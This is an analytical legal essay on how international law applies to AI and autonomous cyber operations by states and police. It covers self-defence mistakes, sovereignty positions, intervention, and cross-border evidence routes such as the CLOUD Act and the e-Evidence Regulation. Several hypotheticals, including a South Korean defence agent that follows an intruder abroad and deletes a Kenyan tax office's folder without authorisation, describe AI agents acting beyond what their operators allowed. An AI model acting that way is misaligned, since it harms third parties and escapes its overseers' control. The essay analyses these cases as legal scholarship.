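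People have made the same mistake. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes took an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's automated combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. The United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible for harm caused by a mistake of fact, and governments including those of Britain, France, Germany and Japan seemed to agree. The United States later paid Iran $131.8 million to settle the case without admitting liability. In 2003, during the Iraq war, the automated system of a US Patriot missile battery wrongly classified a British jet as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew fired, killing both airmen.

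Lawyers have written little about how careful a state must be before it acts in self-defence. On a strict reading of Article 51, an armed attack must actually have occurred, so acting on a mistake is unlawful however careful the state was. The ICJ leaned this way in the Oil Platforms case, where it called the necessity requirement "strict and objective". Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, tentatively suggests that the law might excuse an honest and objectively reasonable mistake when a state has to react on the spot. The Tallinn Manual also judges the decision by what the state knew when it acted.

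When a state uses an automated system, most of the decisions a court would examine are made long before the emergency. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that developers build legal interpretations and value judgments into military software in peacetime, and that these shape what happens in battle. A state claiming a reasonable mistake would therefore have to show that it trained the system on enough good data, tested it in realistic conditions and had lawyers review it. Some lawyers would also require the state to hire hackers to attack the system, run it against rival systems and insist on very high confidence before deployment. This seems right, since the state chose to give up the human check and had years to prepare.

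International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) gives a further reason to concentrate on objective criteria. When software acts faster than its operators can follow, there may be no evidence of anyone's intention. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem raises the same problem for operations that involve no force. Van Benthem imagines a defensive AI system that interferes with another state's sovereignty without its deployers' knowledge, and asks whether the duty to respect sovereignty includes any element of intent. The Articles on State Responsibility impose no general requirement of intent and leave the matter to each rule.

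The deploying state might call the malfunction force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond its control. That defence fails if the state brought the situation about or accepted the risk, and developers know that these systems make mistakes. Similarly, in 1906 a bullet from a French warship's rifle practice accidentally killed an American officer on a passing ship in a Chinese harbour, and the United States obtained reparation because the French officers had not taken proper precautions.

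A rival state that corrupts a system's training data may share responsibility if the system then sinks a third country's ship and the rival could have foreseen that result. The deploying state would still have to show that it had protected and tested the system properly. Two automated systems could also provoke each other into a clash even if each works as its designers intended. Governments now know that their systems will encounter other automated systems, so they can hardly call such a clash unforeseeable.

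AI may also encourage states to act earlier. Grimal and Pollard (2023) argue that it could justify pre-emptive self-defence. But a pre-emptive strike removes the evidence that could show it was unnecessary, because if the predicted attack never comes, the state can say that the strike prevented it.

Even a state with a valid excuse may have to compensate for the losses its act caused, because the Articles leave that question open. More urgently, the country it hit may believe that a war has begun. If the attacker admits the error at once, stops the system and hands over its records, responding with force is no longer necessary, and so is no longer lawful self-defence.

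## Does a cyber operation inside another country's networks need its consent?

A state needs a justification such as self-defence only for an act that would otherwise break international law. Soldiers who cross a border uninvited clearly break it, but governments disagree about whether a state's hacker does so by entering a foreign server from their own country. The United States and the United Kingdom, two of the countries most capable of such operations, have avoided saying that a quiet intrusion is unlawful.

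States already use AI in cyber operations inside other countries' networks. In 2025, China-linked groups used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, against foreign governments and critical infrastructure. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes this as the first large-scale AI-assisted operation to become public.

### Is sovereignty a rule or a principle?

Governments accept that sovereignty matters online, but they disagree about whether it is a separate rule that a state can break or a principle behind narrower rules, such as the bans on force and coercive intervention. If it is a rule, an intelligence service that looks around a foreign ministry's server without changing anything may need the host state's consent. If it is only a principle, the service breaks no international rule, although it probably commits a crime under the host's domestic law.

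The British government regards sovereignty as a principle that does not by itself prohibit cyber operations in another state's networks. Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, argued in 2018 that international law has no specific rule against interfering in those networks without the state's consent, beyond the ban on intervention. The UK government's *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021) restates this position, arguing that a prohibition must have a clear basis in custom or a treaty, which the general concept of sovereignty does not supply. Suella Braverman, a later attorney general, repeated the point in a speech that appears in CCDCOE's *National position of the United Kingdom* (2022).

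Gary Corn and Robert Taylor made the fullest case for this view in their 2017 paper *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber*. Corn was then the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, the military's hacking arm, and Taylor had been a senior Pentagon lawyer. They point out that states apply sovereignty very differently in the air, at sea and in space. Aircraft may not enter foreign airspace uninvited, but ships may often pass through foreign coastal waters, and satellites may fly over any country. States have also always spied on each other without treating espionage as a breach of international law. And where the ICJ has found violations of sovereignty, the offending state had usually sent troops or taken control of land.

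Corn and Taylor also cite the Lotus judgment's remark that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. This is their weakest point, because the judgment immediately goes on to bar states from exercising power in another state's territory. The comparison with ships and satellites is better, but a host state can also use it, because ships may pass under an exception that states accepted, and states have accepted none for networks. The argument from spying is the hardest to answer, since governments usually expel or imprison the spies they catch and seldom accuse the sending state of breaking international law.

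In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (2020), Michael Schmitt, who edited the Tallinn Manual, finds the view that sovereignty is a rule of international law more defensible than the British view that it is not. He relies on treaties, court decisions and state practice. He reported that no other state had publicly taken the British position, and that Britain had entered a reservation when NATO's 2020 cyber doctrine treated sovereignty as a rule. Norway called it a primary rule in 2021, according to CCDCOE, and the European Union and the African Union both did the same in 2024. Britain is now heavily outnumbered, but that does not settle customary law, which also depends on how the states most affected behave.

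### How much must an intrusion do?

Most governments that accept the rule start from the Tallinn Manual's two tests for what breaks it. An operation by one state violates another's sovereignty if it infringes that state's territorial integrity, or if it interferes with or usurps an "inherently governmental" function.

The territorial test concerns effects inside the country, on private machines as well as public ones. Physical damage or injury meets the test unless trivial. A permanent loss of functionality, or damage that forces the owner to replace parts, probably does too. Schmitt's example is the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which hit 35,000 computers and required replacing their hard drives. The Tallinn experts could not agree about lesser effects, such as deleting data without impairing the machine or planting malware that does nothing yet.

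The governmental test requires no damage. It protects work that only a state may do or authorise, such as collecting taxes, running elections and enforcing the law. An AI agent that disrupts the computers of a candidate's campaign interferes with an election even if it damages no machine. A police agent that enters a foreign server to gather evidence usurps the host's law enforcement. The law is unsettled where a government keeps its data abroad. Estonia stores government data in Luxembourg, and Schmitt finds it unclear whether an attack there that impeded the Estonian government would violate Estonia's sovereignty.

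Official positions differ most over intrusions that cause little or no harm:

| Position | Is sovereignty a rule in itself? | What breaches it in a network |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (2018, 2021, 2022) | No | Nothing by itself; the intrusion must amount to intervention or force |
| United States (2021) | Left open | Unspecified; some operations without consent could be unlawful |
| Germany (2021) | Yes | Physical harm and some substantial loss of function, but not negligible effects |
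| European Union (2024) | Yes | Infringing territorial integrity, or interfering with or usurping governmental functions |
| France (2019) | Yes | Any cyberattack on French systems, or any effect in France by digital means |
| African Union (2024) | Yes | Any unauthorised access by a state |

In the text reproduced in CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, the African Union expressly rejects any minimum level of harm for an intrusion to violate sovereignty. It makes the political argument that states differ so widely in technical ability that a rule tolerating harmless intrusions would in practice be a privilege of the strongest. It also denies that a state may respond to a cyberattack by enforcing its law on the territory the attack came from, even if the enforcement does no damage.

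Before the African Union adopted its position, only France, Iran and Switzerland had taken such a strict view, according to Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024). The African Union has 55 members, so its position greatly increased the number of states behind that view. It also covers spying. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) welcomes the position because it makes stealing data from a server in the target country unlawful whether or not the theft does other harm.

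The French armed forces ministry takes a position nearly as broad as the African text, though Schmitt considers its exact limits uncertain. France claims a breach of sovereignty whenever another state produces "any effects" in the country by digital means. It is less clear than under the African text whether this covers an intruder who only reads data.

The German government's *On the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2021) is more permissive of harmless intrusions. It accepts that an operation can breach sovereignty by causing substantial software faults, and that physical consequences elsewhere in the country make a breach very likely. An attack on critical infrastructure, meaning systems a society cannot do without, is a sign of a breach but not enough to prove one.

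The Council of the EU (2024) adopted a declaration for all the member states, so it had to suit both France and Germany. The declaration states that a violation of sovereignty is wrongful even without intervention or force, and it repeats the two Tallinn tests. Both governments can accept this wording because it does not specify how much harm is required for a violation.

The US position is the least clear. In its 2021 statement, which the United Nations published alongside those of other governments, the United States accepted that an operation on another state's territory without its consent could be unlawful even if it falls short of intervention. But it denied that remote operations on foreign computers are unlawful in themselves, and did not say which ones would be unlawful. Opinio Juris lists the United States among the states that accept the rule with a harm threshold. Kurosaki (2026)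 thinks the United States has deliberately avoided committing itself, in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*. Kurosaki's reading fits better with a 2020 speech by the Pentagon's top lawyer, Paul Ney, who saw too little consistent state practice to conclude that customary international law generally forbids such operations.

Kurosaki explains these positions by the states' own interests. A strict rule protects a state that rarely hacks others and barely limits what it does, but it restricts a state with strong hacking services. AI may change this calculation for the strong states. If a foreign service copies the weights of a US company's model (the numbers that make up the trained system), the company's computers keep working normally. The United States would struggle to call the theft a breach under a rule that requires harm to the target system. Poisoning an AI system's training data raises a similar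 problem, because the damage may go unnoticed for months. Researchers have shown that $60 would have been enough to poison parts of some widely used datasets.

Kurosaki expects customary law to move towards the African position. This seems plausible given what governments say, but their actions support it less. China and Russia constantly invoke sovereignty, yet other governments accuse them of some of the largest intrusions. Kurosaki replies, following the ICJ's Nicaragua judgment, that a rule remains intact when a state breaks it and denies doing so. This reply covers China and Russia but not Britain, which openly maintains that there is no such rule.

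If a foreign government had deployed OpenAI's agent in the Medicare case, the African Union's rule would have made the first unauthorised access unlawful. Germany would probably have found the effects negligible, and on the British view Australia would have had no complaint under international law.

### When does an intrusion become intervention?

All sides accept that the ban on intervention applies to networks. Under the ICJ's judgment in the Nicaragua case, an operation breaches the ban only if it uses coercion and concerns a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy.

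In a 2019 study for Chatham House, a London research institute, Harriet Moynihan defines coercion as depriving a state of its free will over its sovereign functions in order to compel an outcome. Altering the vote count in a foreign election is the standard example, because voters' choices no longer decide the result. The British government says attacks on a country's essential medical services or the stability of its financial system can also be coercive, depending on the circumstances.

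Whether an operation counts as intervention can depend as much on its purpose as on its target. Schmitt describes a state that attacks another country's only international port with ransomware, which locks up computers until the victim pays. The attack is an intervention if the state wants to force the country to send its trade through the attacker's own ports, but not if it only wants money.

Lawyers disagree about whether operations that influence people's thinking are coercive. Schmitt thinks disinformation during an election is not necessarily coercive, since voters can still choose. Moynihan argues in Chatham House's worked examples that Russia's hacking of the Democratic Party in 2016, and the release of its emails, may have been coercive because it damaged the open conditions a free election needs. Schmitt's narrower reading is easier to apply, but Moynihan's fits covert operations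 better because voters cannot discount foreign influence they don't know about.

The African Union rejects the idea that coercion must remove all choice, and it counts failed attempts as coercion. Braverman also argued in 2022 that some disruption is coercive even when nobody can name a specific decision the attacker forced on the victim. This broader definition gives Britain back some of the protection it loses by denying that there is a rule of sovereignty. But an AI agent that enters a network to read files coerces nobody under any of these definitions, so the ban on intervention does not cover most espionage.

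### What have states agreed at the United Nations?

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms of responsible behaviour. Under these norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. They should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure that serves the public, or harm another country's computer emergency response teams. They should also answer appropriate requests for help when a country's critical infrastructure is under attack.

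None of the norms calls for a state to ask permission before it enters a foreign network. The norm on requests for help comes closest, because it gives a victim the alternative of asking the host state to deal with the server. The norms are not binding, and Britain cites the voluntary status of the norm on territory as evidence that no customary duty of due diligence yet exists for cyber activity.

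*Cybersecurity*, a page by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists the norms as one part of a UN framework that also covers international law, confidence-building and help for countries with weaker defences. A working group open to all UN members finished its final report in July 2025. The report left the dispute over sovereignty unresolved, but members agreed by consensus to replace the group with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism.

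The Global Mechanism began work in 2026. At its first substantive session, the EU offered to train other countries to write their own legal positions, according to an EEAS statement. Kurosaki reports that the United States opposed giving the mechanism a dedicated group on international law. Without one, the question of consent must share time with every other subject on the agenda. Because the mechanism works by consensus, a single objector can also keep an answer out of its reports.

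### Do states ask before they act?

In November 2016 US Cyber Command attacked the Islamic State group's propaganda network in an operation called Glowing Symphony. Its hackers had obtained administrators' passwords, which they used to lock out the group's members and delete videos and other files. Some of the material was on servers rented from hosting companies in countries far from the war, including US allies in Europe.

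The *Washington Post* reported in May 2017 that US officials had argued fiercely over whether to tell those countries about the plan. Pentagon officials thought the military could act without giving notice. Officials at the CIA, the FBI and the State Department feared that allies who found out later would cooperate less on intelligence and policing. According to the newspaper, the government told about fifteen countries and acted in only five or six.

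Officials also worried about side effects. In 2008, a US military operation against a single extremist web forum had accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas, the same newspaper later reported.

The argument in 2016 was mainly about notice, which differs from asking permission because a host state told of an operation in advance can object, but the acting state has not promised to stop. The debate is therefore weak evidence that the United States felt legally obliged to obtain consent. Corn and Taylor's 2017 article defends operations of this kind. They accept that planners should take the host's sovereignty into account, but deny that it bars an operation against terrorists' servers in a third country. Corn was the senior lawyer of the command that had carried out Glowing Symphony, so the article is more useful as a guide to US thinking than as neutral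 scholarship.

The United States asks for consent when it needs the host's cooperation. Since 2018, Cyber Command has sent teams to search for intruders in the government networks of partners such as Estonia, Lithuania, Croatia and Ukraine, at their invitation. The host grants access and can watch the work. Asking carries little risk in these cases, whereas a warning to fifteen governments about a secret operation could leak to the target.

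In 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme that would have raised the question of consent on a much larger scale. Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems, or HACCS, targeted botnets, which are networks of other people's computers that an attacker has infected and controls. Researchers were to develop ways to find infected networks from outside and identify the malware, then collect known software flaws that could serve as entry points. Finally, they would build software agents that could enter through those flaws, move around the network without human direction and disable the malware, with as little harm to the machines as possible.

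The infected computers would belong to bystanders, many of them abroad. Removing the malware would benefit the owners, and a host government might well have agreed if asked, but the International Law Commission's commentary does not let a state presume consent on that ground. Under the African Union's rule, each entry into a computer in a member state would be unlawful, however carefully the agent removed the malware. Under the territorial test in the Tallinn Manual, removing malware from a machine that keeps working would probably not be a breach, but mistakenly disabling a hospital's computers would be. There is no public evidence that the United States has released HACCS agents into foreign networks. The programme therefore shows what capability the Pentagon wanted, but not whether it thought it could use that capability lawfully.

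### What if nobody meant the agent to go there?

In an October 2026 post for EJIL: Talk!, Tsvetelina van Benthem assumes that a rule of sovereignty exists and uses governments' published positions to determine what a breach requires. The incidents she cites, including the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions, involved companies, but she expects that similar events may soon arise between states.

Germany's position suggests that intent matters for the ban on intervention but not for sovereignty. Germany holds that a state breaches the ban only if it intends to intervene, since the ban would otherwise be too broad. Its account of sovereignty describes effects and does not mention intent. The African Union likewise defines a breach of sovereignty by the access itself.

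Schmitt reaches the same conclusion and applies it to autonomous software. A person decides to use the software, so the state remains responsible for what it does. In one of his examples, a state sends an autonomous program only to map a foreign system, but the program unexpectedly damages it. Schmitt would find a breach of sovereignty, because a breach does not require intent.

In another example, a program steals vaccine research during a pandemic. The laboratories shut down to check their data, which delays the vaccine. Managing a pandemic is a matter for each state to decide, but the theft was not meant to obstruct the response, so on Schmitt's account it was not an unlawful intervention.

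Older cases about land support him on sovereignty. In 2015 the ICJ found that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty by digging channels and keeping troops on a disputed wetland. Nicaragua claimed the land as its own, but this was no defence once the Court had decided that it belonged to Costa Rica.

The main objection is that a state might have taken every reasonable precaution. Lawyers have not settled whether an honest and reasonable mistake excuses a breach of sovereignty, as it can in human rights law. Schmitt argues against excusing such mistakes. If they were excused, the host state would bear the loss itself, because a state owes reparation only for a wrongful act. He adds that a state should carry more of the risk if it gives up control over an operation.

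This is persuasive where an agent has broken something. It is harsher when combined with the African Union's rule, under which a state would commit a wrongful act whenever its agent strayed into a foreign server, even for a second and without consequences. A harm threshold excludes such accidents, but a rule without one needs some other limit, which could be foreseeability. International Law Blog distinguishes whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct from whether the link between them is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. A state that deploys an agent able to leave its own network can foresee that the agent may do so, so this limit would excuse very few of the cases van Benthem has in mind.

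### An agent that follows its attacker

Suppose South Korea's defence ministry runs an AI agent to protect its network. An intruder steals some files, and the agent follows the trail to a rented server at a hosting company in Portugal, then to a county tax office's server in Kenya. It logs in to both with passwords the intruder left behind. In Portugal it deletes the stolen files and the intruder's tools. In Kenya it deletes the same things, along with a folder the tax office needs, so the office cannot send bills for two days. The ministry had told the agent to recover the files but had not told it to act abroad, and neither Portugal nor Kenya knew about the operation.

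On the British view, South Korea has broken no international rule in Portugal, because it has coerced nobody. The Kenyan case is slightly harder, since taxation is a matter for Kenya to decide and Braverman's broader idea of coercion might cover a disruption that forced no particular decision. But the ministry was not trying to influence Kenyan taxation, so this is probably not intervention either. Kenya and Portugal could still treat the intrusions as crimes under their own law.

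On the French view, South Korea has violated the sovereignty of both Portugal and Kenya, because an organ of the South Korean state produced effects on their territory by digital means. France sets no minimum for those effects, so deleting the intruder's tools in Portugal is a violation just as deleting tax records in Kenya is. Kenya could also rely on the African Union's position, under which logging in was already unlawful.

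Under the Tallinn tests, the agent breached Kenya's sovereignty by interfering with tax collection, an inherently governmental function, even if the office later restores everything from a backup. In Portugal, the hosting company's server still works and the agent removed only files that the company did not use. The Tallinn experts were divided about whether deletions of that kind breach sovereignty.

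Portugal has a better argument under the governmental test. It can argue that tracking down stolen property and removing it from the thief's possession is police work, which only Portugal may do or authorise on its territory. South Korea would reply that its agent was defending a network, not enforcing the law. That reply is fairly strong for the intruder's tools, which threatened the ministry, but weaker for the stolen files, because the agent deleted them after the theft and doing so stopped no attack. If the agent also kept a copy of the server's logs for a prosecution, Portugal would almost certainly be right.

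If South Korea never meant the agent to leave the country, it can use that as a defense only against a claim of intervention. It cannot justify the deletions as a countermeasure unless Portugal or Kenya had wronged it.

The ministry could have avoided the dispute by asking Portugal for consent. The Portuguese authorities could have had the server taken offline, though the intruder might have moved the files before they read the request. A ministry that expects to chase intruders can seek permission in advance from the countries where they most often rent servers. If those countries refuse, it can set the agent to stop at the edge of the ministry's own network and report where the trail leads.

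## Can police reach computers and data abroad without the host's permission?

Police who send an AI agent to collect evidence abroad are enforcing the law there, which requires the host state's consent or another legal basis. They cannot say they are only defending a network, as South Korea's defence ministry could.

Police therefore normally request mutual legal assistance, which means asking the other state to gather the evidence through its own police and courts. If a Dutch detective wants files from a server in Nairobi, Dutch officials write to the Kenyan authority that handles such requests. Kenyan officials check the request against Kenyan law and often ask whether the conduct would also be a crime in Kenya. A Kenyan court then orders the owner to hand over the files, and the evidence returns through the same channel. Kenya can refuse any request, so evidence is gathered only with its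 express consent, and no foreign officer or software touches the server.

The main drawback is delay. Global Law Experts, a legal directory, puts the usual wait at six to eighteen months, by which time a company may have deleted the records. Demand has also grown, because ordinary crimes now leave traces with foreign companies. The European Commission estimates that investigators need electronic evidence in 85% of criminal cases. The investigation of a burglary in Lyon, with a French thief and a French victim, may depend on messages held by a company in California. Sometimes the police don't even know which country to ask. A 2022 protocol on electronic evidence (text published by the UK government, 2022) refers to data in "foreign, multiple or unknown jurisdictions".

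States have responded with several quicker routes. Most of them replace the host state's decision in each case with somebody else's.

### If the account holder agrees

Article 32 of the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lets police access some data abroad without the other state's authorisation. The convention had 67 parties by late 2022 and has gained more since. Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, explains the rule in *Trans-border access to stored computer data under Article 32* (2024). Under Article 32(a), police may read public data wherever it is. Under Article 32(b), they may also access private data in another party's territory if they have the "lawful and voluntary consent" of a person with lawful authority to disclose it. No party may opt out of the article.

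Under Article 32(b) of the Budapest Convention, a fraud victim in Rotterdam can open her mailbox for Dutch police even if the messages are on a server in Portugal. Portugal consented to this in general by joining the treaty. The article is thus one of the specific rules that give a private person's consent effect between states. It does not bind countries outside the treaty, such as Russia, which objected to the article and never joined.

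According to a non-binding 2014 guidance note by the Council of Europe, who has lawful authority to disclose data depends on the circumstances. Under the note, people may disclose their own email, but a service provider probably cannot consent for its customers, because it only holds their data. Consent must also be voluntary, so a password that police find or trick a suspect into revealing does not count as consent.

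The FBI had already copied data from abroad without such consent. In 2000 it lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview, recorded their passwords and used them to copy files from computers in Russia. A US court admitted the evidence, but in 2002 Russia's security service opened a criminal case against one of the FBI agents for hacking. In 2012 a Council of Europe report found that several kinds of cross-border access already in use went beyond what Article 32 allows.

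An investigator's AI agent could use Article 32(b), but the wording would exclude some obvious ways of running one. Police must gain access "through a computer system in its territory", so on a strict reading the article does not cover Dutch police who run the agent on rented servers in Ireland. The agent must also stay within the account holder's own authority, even if the mailbox login opens colleagues' folders. If the suspect's AI assistant hands over files when the police agent asks for them, it is doubtful that any person has consented.

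### Ordering the company to hand over the data

In December 2013 a US judge issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drugs investigation. The emails were on a server in Dublin, but Microsoft staff in the United States could retrieve them. Microsoft refused, arguing that the search would take place in Ireland. The government argued that it would take place in the United States, where Microsoft would hand over the emails. Ireland told the appeals court that it would quickly consider a request for legal assistance, and that nobody should take its decision to stay out of the case as consent.

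Microsoft won in the appeals court in 2016. The Supreme Court was considering the case when Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, which ended the dispute. The Act requires a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data that it possesses or controls, wherever the data is stored. It does not require the consent of the customer or the country where the server is located.

The provider can object on grounds of comity, the respect that courts show for other countries' laws. The Act's own procedure for this applies only if the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States, and if disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has a special agreement with the US government. A judge then weighs factors including both governments' interests, the penalties the provider faces and whether investigators could get the evidence another way. If the country has no such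 agreement, the provider has to rely on older case law.

Those special agreements, which the Act calls executive agreements, make the other state's consent part of the process again. Each government lifts the legal barriers that would stop its companies from obeying the other's orders. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. British investigators gained most, because the largest providers are American. In the first two years they sent US companies more than 20,000 orders, while US investigators sent British companies 63.

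Defenders and critics of the CLOUD Act disagree about whether it infringes the sovereignty of a country like Ireland. Defenders say that an order under the Act is addressed to a company in the United States, which the Lotus judgment allows, and that the Budapest Convention lets a state order people on its territory to produce data they control. Critics answer that Microsoft staff retrieving data stored in Dublin would be searching there on the US government's behalf. The defenders have the better legal case, since courts have long ordered companies to fetch papers from foreign branches. But an order may still force the company to break the host state's law.

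Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a foreign court's or agency's order to transfer personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. This restores the host state's role in the decision. However, the article leaves open other legal grounds for transfer, including important public interests recognised by EU or national law, so it limits foreign orders without blocking them all. A company that receives a US order risks a contempt ruling if it refuses and a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover if it complies in breach of the GDPR. In 2019, the EU and the United States began negotiating an agreement to remove this conflict.

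This route lets the government compel the company to retrieve the data through access it already has, but it does not authorize a police agent to enter the foreign server. An FBI software agent that logged in to the Dublin server with a borrowed password would be doing what Microsoft had accused the government of doing.

### A state that must object in time

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied in every member state except Denmark since 18 August 2026, as Clifford Chance's *EU e-Evidence Regulation and Directive* (2026) explains. It lets judicial authorities in one member state send orders for data directly to a provider in another. The provider has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. The older European Investigation Order, which goes through the other state's authorities, normally allows 90 days.

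Providers that offer services in the EU must appoint an office or legal representative there to receive the orders, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026). The location of the data is not decisive, according to Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026), and a provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

An order for a subscriber's name and address needs no notice to another state. For the content of messages, and for most data on who contacted whom, the issuing authority must also notify the state where the provider's office or representative is. HaystackID's *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today* lists four grounds on which that state can refuse:

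- legal immunities and privileges, including protections for the press
- a manifest breach of fundamental rights
- double jeopardy, where a court has already tried the person for the same offence
- conduct that is not a crime in the notified state, apart from a list of serious offences

The notified state has ten days to object. In ordinary cases the provider holds the data until then and sends it if nobody objects, as ComplexDiscovery's *Seven Days Out* describes. Silence counts as consent because the member states agreed to this beforehand, much as coastal states did for marine research. In an emergency the notified state has 96 hours to object, but the provider must send the data within eight, so an objection may arrive after the provider has sent it. The investigators must then delete the data or accept limits on its use.

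The state with the right to object may have little connection with the case. Suppose French investigators want messages that a Portuguese resident sent through a US company whose EU office is in Dublin. Ireland receives the notice even if the messages are on a server in Finland or Kenya, and the country where the server is located receives none. The issuing authority need not notify any state when it has reason to believe that the offence took place in its own country and that the person whose data it wants lives there.

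The system has also started unevenly. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports significant gaps in implementation in the Netherlands and many other member states. If the authority that should examine the notices is not ready, investigators can infer very little from its silence. AI could make this worse because, although judges must approve orders for content, software can prepare those orders far faster than officials in Dublin can read them.

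### The UN convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime lets the host state decide whether foreign police may reach computers and data on its territory. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and states may sign it until 31 December 2026, according to UNODC. The convention is still far from taking effect. In April 2026, Vietnam became the third country to ratify it, according to Việt Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*. After the signing ceremony in October 2025, the United States told The Record that it was still reviewing the text.

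The convention gives states 24-hour contact points and lets them ask each other to preserve data before sending a full request. But it has no counterpart to Article 32(b), so it would not let police open a foreign mailbox with only the owner's permission. Its definition of electronic data includes programs, so if a criminal's AI agent were running on a foreign server, investigators could ask the host state for a copy of the agent's code. That would be more cautious than sending their own agent to examine it.

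| Route | Whose agreement it relies on | Can the country where the data is refuse? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | The host state, case by case | Yes | 6 to 18 months |
| Budapest Convention, Article 32(b) | The person entitled to disclose the data | No; it agreed when it joined | As soon as the person agrees |
| CLOUD Act | Nobody's abroad, unless there is an executive agreement | No, though the provider may challenge the order | Set by the order |
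| GDPR, Article 48 | The EU or a member state, by treaty | Yes, under the treaty, subject to other grounds for transfer | Set by the treaty |
| e-Evidence, message content | The state of the provider's EU office, if it does not object | Only if it is also that state | 10 days, or 8 hours |
| UN convention, once in force | The host state, case by case | Yes | No general deadline |

None of these routes would let police break into a computer abroad or delete anything on it. Police have done both.

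### Playpen

In February 2015 the FBI seized the server of Playpen, a website where users traded images of child sexual abuse. Visitors reached it through Tor, a network that hides their location. The FBI kept the site running for two weeks from a government building in Virginia. When someone logged in, the site sent code that made that person's computer report its internet (IP) address and other identifying details to the FBI. One judge in Virginia had authorized all of this with one warrant.

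Most of the computers were abroad. In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Transcript of Evidentiary Hearing Continued* (2016), defence lawyers cite FBI records showing 8,713 IP addresses, of which 7,281 (about 84%) were in 120 countries and territories outside the United States. EFF, a US digital rights group, puts the total at about 8,000 devices in 120 countries.

The warrant's first page named only the Eastern District of Virginia, but page 29 of the application mentioned computers "wherever located". The Justice Department had meanwhile told the committee that writes the federal rules of criminal procedure that a proposed change to the warrant rule would not authorise searches in foreign countries. Since the change took effect in December 2016, judges have been able to issue warrants for computers whose location a suspect has concealed.

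The prosecutors answered that the judge must have understood the plan because a website is open to the whole world. They said that foreign users had "reached into the United States" for the images, and that three defendants from Washington state could not rely on the rights of people in other countries. US appeals courts later let prosecutors use this kind of evidence, mainly because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. Those rulings settle how US courts treat US defendants, but not whether the FBI needed consent from the governments of the 120 countries, which it had not sought.

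The FBI's best excuse is that it could not know where a computer was until its code had run there. That works for the first few foreign computers, but it is weaker for the seven thousand or so that followed, when the FBI could see that its code was running abroad. The warrant application had also mentioned foreign-language forums on the site, which suggested that some users were outside the United States. Other governments seem to have been content with the result. The FBI passed them leads and by 2017 counted 548 arrests abroad. A state that prosecutes people on such evidence has probably waived its own objection to the search, but it cannot waive the objections of other states.

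An AI agent tracing suspects through Tor would face the same difficulty, since it has to act on a machine to learn where the machine is. Its operators could make it collect the location first and stop if the machine is abroad. Collecting the location would still be a small act of law enforcement in another country, but it would be much easier to defend than a search of the hard drive, and the police would then know which state to ask for permission.

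### Emotet

Emotet was malware that spread through infected Word documents, and the criminals behind it sold access to infected computers to other gangs. In January 2021 police took over the servers that controlled it. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists eight participating countries: the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine.

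Computers infected with Emotet regularly fetched updates from the gang's servers. Police replaced the malware on servers in their own countries with a different file. Infected computers downloaded it at their next update and lost contact with the gang. Dutch police carried out the decisive step, according to CyberScoop's *FBI leaned on Dutch cops' hacking in Emotet disruption*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* counts about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. It stresses that foreign police, working with the FBI, placed the file.

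The file also contained an instruction to uninstall Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April 2021, by each computer's own clock. Europol confirmed in SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* that Germany's federal police, the BKA, led this part. By then the BKA had redirected more than 50,000 systems to its own servers. Nobody had asked the owners for permission. FBI staff had warned authorities in more than 50 countries about compromised servers there, but those warnings were not requests for permission to delete anything. Apart from the countries that took part, no government is publicly known to have agreed to the deletion.

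In *Seizing the Means of Disruption*, Rosenberg (2023) regards the January step as fairly unproblematic, because each police force acted on its own territory, and the April step as much more controversial. In April, code that the police wrote ran on computers abroad and did there what the police intended. The police could say that they never entered a foreign computer, because they only changed a file at home that foreign computers then downloaded. Emotet's developers could have said the same about their updates, and no prosecutor would accept it from them.

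Germany could defend the deletion under its own position on cyber operations, published a month earlier, which holds that negligible effects do not breach sovereignty. Removing malware from a working computer looks negligible. But the BKA said it had redirected the systems partly to seize evidence, which weakens this defence. The host state reserves the seizure of evidence for its own police, however little it disturbs the computer.

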